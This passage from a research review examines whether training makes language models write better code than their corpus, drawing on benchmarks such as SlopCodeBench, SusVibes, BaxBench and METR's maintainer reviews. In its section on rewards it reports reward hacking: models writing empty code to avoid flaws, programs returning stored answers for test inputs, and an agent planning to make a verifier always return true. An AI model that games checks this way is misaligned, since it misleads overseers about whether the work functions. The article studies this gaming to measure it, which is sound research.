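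Yao and colleagues also compared this training with imitation of good solutions. On SafeSQL, the model trained by imitation wrote programs that worked and were secure 72.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the model trained on both rewards. On APPS+, the corresponding figures were 46.6% and 62.0%. Imitation did better in one case, the smallest model on a broader security benchmark, by 45.7% to 39.6%. Asking the untrained 7-billion-parameter model for maintainable code raised its combined score on APPS+ only from 10.8% to 16.0%.

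These comparisons somewhat favour the reward-trained models, because the same automatic checks provided both the reward and the evaluation. Passing MyPy is also a narrow measure of maintainability, since a function can have perfect type annotations and still be hard to follow.

### Rewards for having no flaws

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing the quality check. It learned to write empty code or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities because they do nothing, so they added the tests to the reward.

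Kadam concludes from this and similar work that models rewarded only for code quality end up writing degenerate code. The later results from Yao and colleagues are mixed. On APPS+, a quality-only reward cut their smallest model's share of working programs from 19.7% to 4.4%, while 99.8% passed the type check. But the 7-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way, still solved 56.5% of the problems. Stronger models may be more likely to keep solving the problems because they can add the annotations and leave the rest of the program intact.

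Less extreme forms of gaming can be harder to notice. In one study Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the code revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. In another, effectively empty output received a perfect score on a standard maintainability index.

Adding tests to the reward stops models from earning a high reward with an empty program, but models can game tests too. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers counts as correct, though it would be useless on any other input. Kadam describes an agent that, during training at a leading laboratory, planned to make a verification function always return true. On a benchmark designed to catch programs written only to satisfy particular tests, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

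### A quality reward that people could check

Human judges can show whether people prefer code with a higher automatic score. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three small models with a quality reward and, as a control, ran the same training without it.

Their quality score combines existing tools with new checks for maintainability, security, performance and reliability. Each problem found has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark through 1 for a low-severity issue and 2.5 for a medium one to 10 for a critical one. If the weights add up to W, the score is

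quality = 1 / (1 + W)

so a program with no findings scores 1, one low-severity issue halves the score, and one critical issue reduces it to 0.09. The full reward was 20% for correct formatting, 30% for the share of tests passed and 50% for quality.

The training data was 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped generate. Robeyns and Aitchison made their own problems because standard benchmarks gave models too few chances to make mistakes with things like passwords and error handling. The table shows the results on held-out problems, with the control run listed first in each pair.

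| Model | Quality score, control and quality-trained | Correctness score, control and quality-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 and 0.878 | 0.567 and 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 and 0.894 | 0.601 and 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 and 0.864 | 0.305 and 0.217 |

Code quality rose for all three models. OLMo lost more than a quarter of its correctness score, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer. Their weighting may partly explain the loss. A program that fails every test but has no quality issues earns 0.70, more than the 0.64 for one that passes every test but has a single medium-severity issue. A weak model that seldom solves the problem can therefore gain more by tidying its code than by trying to make it correct.

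The human comparison used only the Qwen models. Expert annotators saw pairs of programs in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the higher-quality one. They chose the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to exploit quirks of the automatic checks. But its programs were also more often correct, so the annotators may sometimes have chosen a program because it worked.

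One published pair of programs includes defensive code similar to what the complaint describes. Both programs add up the list elements at Fibonacci-numbered positions. The control model's version guards against positions beyond the end of the list, although its loop already rules them out, and imports a library it never uses. The quality-trained model's version has neither fault and adds type annotations, but it starts with a special case for an empty list, which the rest of the function would have handled anyway. On average, the quality-trained models wrote shorter code than the controls. So training on tests need not make a model's code longer if the reward also covers quality, at least on small problems like these.

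### Imitation, preferences and rewards on the same signal

One of Kadam's experiments comes close to the comparison missing from the 2021 work on ranking code. He trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways, with all labels coming from tests and code analysers. The first was to imitate programs that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. The second used DPO on pairs of passing programs, preferring the one with fewer findings. The third used GRPO, with a reward for passing the tests with no findings.

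Each trained model then wrote four programs per task, and an automatic ranker used the public tests and the analysers to pick one. The untrained model did the same, so that extra samples alone couldn't explain a gain. The table shows the results for the 31-billion-parameter model. Cognitive complexity measures how hard a function's control flow is to follow, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5. The contest problems date from after the model's training.

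| Training and selection | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, one sample | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 27.7% |
| No extra training, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, best of four | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 27.3% |
| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 28.0% |
| GRPO, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 28.1% |

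GRPO reduced the analyser's findings most, but the other measures hardly changed. The trained models did not differ significantly from the untrained model's best of four samples in seven of eight comparisons, which covered complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks that run the code. Human raters using the same five-point scale also scored every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-four. Most of the improvement over a single sample therefore came from choosing among more samples, and further training mainly reduced the faults that the analysers report.

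Of the two middle methods, imitation copies good programs, while DPO learns by comparing better programs with worse ones. This difference matters most for the argument about RLHF. On both Gemma models, DPO left slightly fewer findings than imitation, by 1.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 lines, but the judge scored imitation slightly higher. When analysers supplied the labels, learning from comparisons had no clear advantage over copying well-chosen examples. Programmers who could recognise readable code might supply better labels, but Kadam did not test training on human preferences.

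## Current models' code compared with human code

The models that programmers use today have had most of the kinds of training described so far. The claim that a model exceeds its corpus holds for them if their code is better than the average code in their corpus. Researchers have often measured the quality of models' code, but rarely that of the corpus. They usually compare models with human code that is easy to obtain, such as maintained projects, reference solutions or patches that projects have accepted. This code is probably better than the average file on GitHub, so a model could do worse than these examples and still exceed its corpus.

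### Agents that extend their own programs

Most coding tests end as soon as the program works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text, and later has to add support for other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent receives the new specification and its existing program, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design.

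The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in overgrown functions. Each function has a mass of

cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

where cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 49 lines has a mass of 84. If the rest of the program is ten functions with a complexity of 3 and nine lines each, their combined mass is 90 and the erosion is 84/174, or 0.48.

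Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. GPT 5.5 had the highest success rate of the 15 models, passing every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

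Orlanski and colleagues then took the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with under 100 GitHub stars | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Over 10,000 stars | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All 473 repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
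| GPT 5.5 with a prompt against bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the repositories' code and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, and had no matching list of human bad habits. However, nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code, which is a fault whoever writes it. The agents were also writing new command-line programs and servers, and were told to meet the specification and "That is all you need to do." The human repositories contain many other kinds of software, often maintained for years. A fairer test would give programmers the same 36 problems and instructions.

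Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per stage compared with 0.005 per sampled commit in the repositories. This is weaker evidence, because a stage adds a whole feature, while the work between two sampled commits could be much more or less than that.

The table's last row shows that GPT 5.5 wrote code that scored about as well as the human code when the prompt told it to avoid faults such as needless checks, heavy nesting and very large functions. Erosion fell well below the human average, but the share of stages where every test passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Some of the improvement may be specific to these measures, since the prompt named several of the faults they count. Even so, the model's default code was much worse than the code it wrote with this prompt, which is evidence against the writing claim for maintainability.

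### Whether the repositories represent the corpus

The 473 repositories are all maintained projects, and the researchers chose similar numbers from each level of popularity. Repositories with few stars scored almost the same as famous ones, so popularity seems to make little difference to these two measures. But a training corpus also contains abandoned projects, homework and copied snippets, and this sample can't show how unmaintained code would score.

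If half of the agents' training corpus resembled the 473 repositories, the other half would need a verbosity of 0.69 to bring the corpus average up to the agents' 0.44. It would also need an erosion of 1.02 to match the agents' erosion, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. If only a quarter of the corpus resembled the repositories, the rest would need 0.52 for verbosity and 0.79 for erosion. The agents' default code was therefore probably worse than their corpus on these two measures, unless unmaintained code is far worse than anything typical of the sample. When developers filter out poor code before training, the model's code compares even less favorably with its corpus.

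Other comparisons with human code had broadly similar results. Kadam cites a study in which four older models wrote Java with more signs of poor design than professional reference solutions, and the gap grew on harder tasks. In another study, projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor had a lasting rise in complexity and analyser warnings. But whether models write longer code than humans depends on the task. On short problems with reference solutions, models tended to write shorter but more complicated code than the human version.

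### Security on tasks that people got wrong

To test the security of agents' code, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks drawn from the histories of open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a programmer first wrote with a vulnerability that someone later repaired. They removed the feature from the project, described what it should do without mentioning the vulnerability, and had agents write it again. Separate tests then checked whether the agents' code worked and whether it was secure.

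The agent that wrote the most working code used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks, but worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8%. One task was a password check in the web framework Django. The secure version performs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Someone trying out the login page would notice nothing wrong, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

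About 21% of the agent's working solutions were secure, whereas the original programmers' first versions were all vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues included only features whose first versions were vulnerable, so this difference doesn't show that the agent is better than programmers. A study of Copilot that Kadam cites has the same problem, because it used C and C++ tasks where people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the vulnerability more often than it wrote the repaired version, but less consistently than a person would have. To test whether models outperform human programmers, researchers would need tasks chosen without knowing how the programmers had done.

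When the researchers told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Forgetting about security therefore does not fully explain the agents' insecure code.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested the security of model-written programs by attacking the finished programs. Models wrote 28 kinds of web backend, the server side of an application, in 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each kind, and a program counted as secure only if every attack failed. In February 2025, the best model wrote correct and secure programs 35% of the time, and attacks succeeded on around half of the working programs.

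Kadam published newer results for both benchmarks in October 2026. On BaxBench, three leading closed models wrote correct and secure programs 56 to 59% of the time, and the leading open models 40 to 52%. This is a large improvement in 20 months, although the tasks have been public throughout and some may have entered the training data. On SusVibes, the same models passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than they passed the security tests, which means even the newest agents still write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

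### Efficiency and the effect of stronger models

Efficiency benchmarks have the clearest human baseline, because they time a model's program against a human solution to the same problem. On EffiBench, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human solutions, according to Kadam. EffiBench-X, a later version in six languages, also found that models did worse than human experts, especially in Java, C++ and Go. But the human solutions in such benchmarks are chosen to be fast, so a program that takes three times as long as an expert's may still be no slower than typical code in the training data.

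Kadam tested whether more capable models also write better code by default. He measured the capability of thirteen current models by how many recent programming contest problems they solved on the first attempt, and correlated this with the quality of their code on other tasks.

| Measure of quality | Correlation with contest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
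| AI judge's score for maintainability | 0.90 |
| Working and secure code on CWEval | 0.95 |
| Working and secure code on BaxBench | 0.97 |
| Efficiency on EvalPerf | 0.22 |
| Efficiency on Mercury | 0.15 |

The more capable models wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not clearly more efficient code. The correlation between capability and efficiency was 0.22, but with only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. A moderate link is therefore possible, though it would be weaker than the link for either maintainability or security.

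Efficiency did rise with capability on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, where the task is to make an existing project faster. Here the measure of capability was success on long engineering tasks, and the correlations were 0.95 and 0.98. Stronger models can evidently make code faster when that is the task, but they don't write faster code on ordinary requests, so this is another case in which a model's default output falls short of what it can do.

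On SlopCodeBench, the models that did better on the engineering tasks had much less erosion (correlation −0.97). The gap between agents and the 473 repositories may therefore be smaller for the newest models than for those Orlanski and colleagues tested.

### Better code among a few samples

If a model can write better code than it does by default, sampling several programs and choosing well among them should find some of it. Kadam tested this method, called best-of-n, on four models, choosing programs with the test-and-analyser ranker from his training experiments. He compared it with five common techniques at four model calls per task: telling the model to write good code, having it plan first, having it revise its own work, adding a reviewer, and retrieving relevant examples. Best-of-n matched or beat each technique in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures the ranker didn't use.

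He then ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On the property each technique was meant to improve, one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, 22 did worse by more than the margin, and 43 differed from it by less than the margin. With 66 comparisons, chance alone should produce about two wins, so the one win is little evidence that the technique is better than best-of-n.

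Best-of-n can pick a secure program only if the model wrote one. The ranker's success is therefore evidence that the model could already write better code but didn't always do so by default. Because outside tools did the ranking, this isn't evidence that the model could tell which of its programs was best. Four samples also reveal only code that the model writes fairly often.

The gains were also modest. On BaxBench, choosing among four samples raised Gemma 4 31B's share of correct and secure programs from 33% to 40%. If the model had a 33% chance of success on every task, a perfect ranker would have reached 80%. Either the ranker missed many good programs, or the model nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gain was 2 points, within the margin of error.

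One author, an employee of the company Cerby, did the whole project. Language models screened the studies in his review and extracted their results, and he reviewed their decisions. A second person checked a sample of the entries and disagreed with 21% of them. This mainly affects the review, because the experiments don't depend on those entries. In the experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test, but a judge from another company ranked it similarly. The author and a colleague were the two main human raters.

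### Maintainers' judgements of agent patches

Analysers and AI judges can miss what matters to a project's maintainers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written to resolve real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches for the same kind of issue, without knowing who or what had written each patch.

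The projects had merged all of the human patches years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score an agent could reasonably get. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' test-passing patches. They rejected some for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards, and others because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

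The study doesn't show that agents write worse patches than people under equal conditions. Most of the human patches had probably been reviewed and revised before they were merged, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Some maintainers may also have recognised the old human patches. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger designs. In an earlier, smaller comparison, the human changes averaged over 500 lines, but METR staff reviewed the code themselves.

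The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of maintainability in whole projects, Kadam reports that leading models lost only 1.3 to 7.6 points for poor quality. That benchmark uses different tasks and standards, so the smaller gap may not mean that models have improved. Model rankings also vary between studies. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, but in SlopCodeBench, code from the later GPT 5.4 and 5.5 showed less erosion than code from any Anthropic model.

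### Why finished models can't isolate RLHF

These results reflect the combined effect of everything a developer did. A coding model's habits may come from filtered training data, supervised fine-tuning, human preferences or rewards for passing tests. An agent also works inside software that gives it instructions and tools. This software seems to matter little for erosion, since Kimi K2.5 scored between 0.71 and 0.72 in three agent programs. The differences in erosion between models therefore probably come mostly from training, but the scores can't show which stage caused them.

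Verbose code could come from raters' preference for longer answers or from a reward for passing tests. An agent that imitates the code in its context would also repeat unnecessary code it wrote earlier.

Zhao and colleagues compared two generations of Gemini on SusVibes. In one agent program, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code for twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models in the study solved, 21% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30% for the older model. The researchers conclude that current training for reasoning improves correctness but isn't enough to make code secure. This fits the experiments in which models trained only on tests wrote less secure code. However, the two Geminis may differ in training data, size and preference training, so the comparison can't show that training for reasoning caused the drop in security.

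Even a developer who could remove one stage at a time would have trouble measuring how much each stage contributed. Suppose a base model writes the parameterised query 20% of the time, and that filtering the corpus and preference training each multiply its odds by 7.4. In either order, the first stage would raise the share by 45 points, to 65%, and the second would raise it by 28 points, to 93%. The second would appear to contribute less only because there is less left to improve.

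It would be useful to train two copies of the same model, only one of them with human-preference training, and compare the code they write by default on tasks like those in SlopCodeBench and SusVibes. Kadam's comparison of training methods doesn't isolate the effect of human-preference training, because it used no human preferences and Gemma had already been through its developer's instruction training. Testing whether models write better code than is typical of their training data would also require a random sample of that data, scored in the same way as the models' code.
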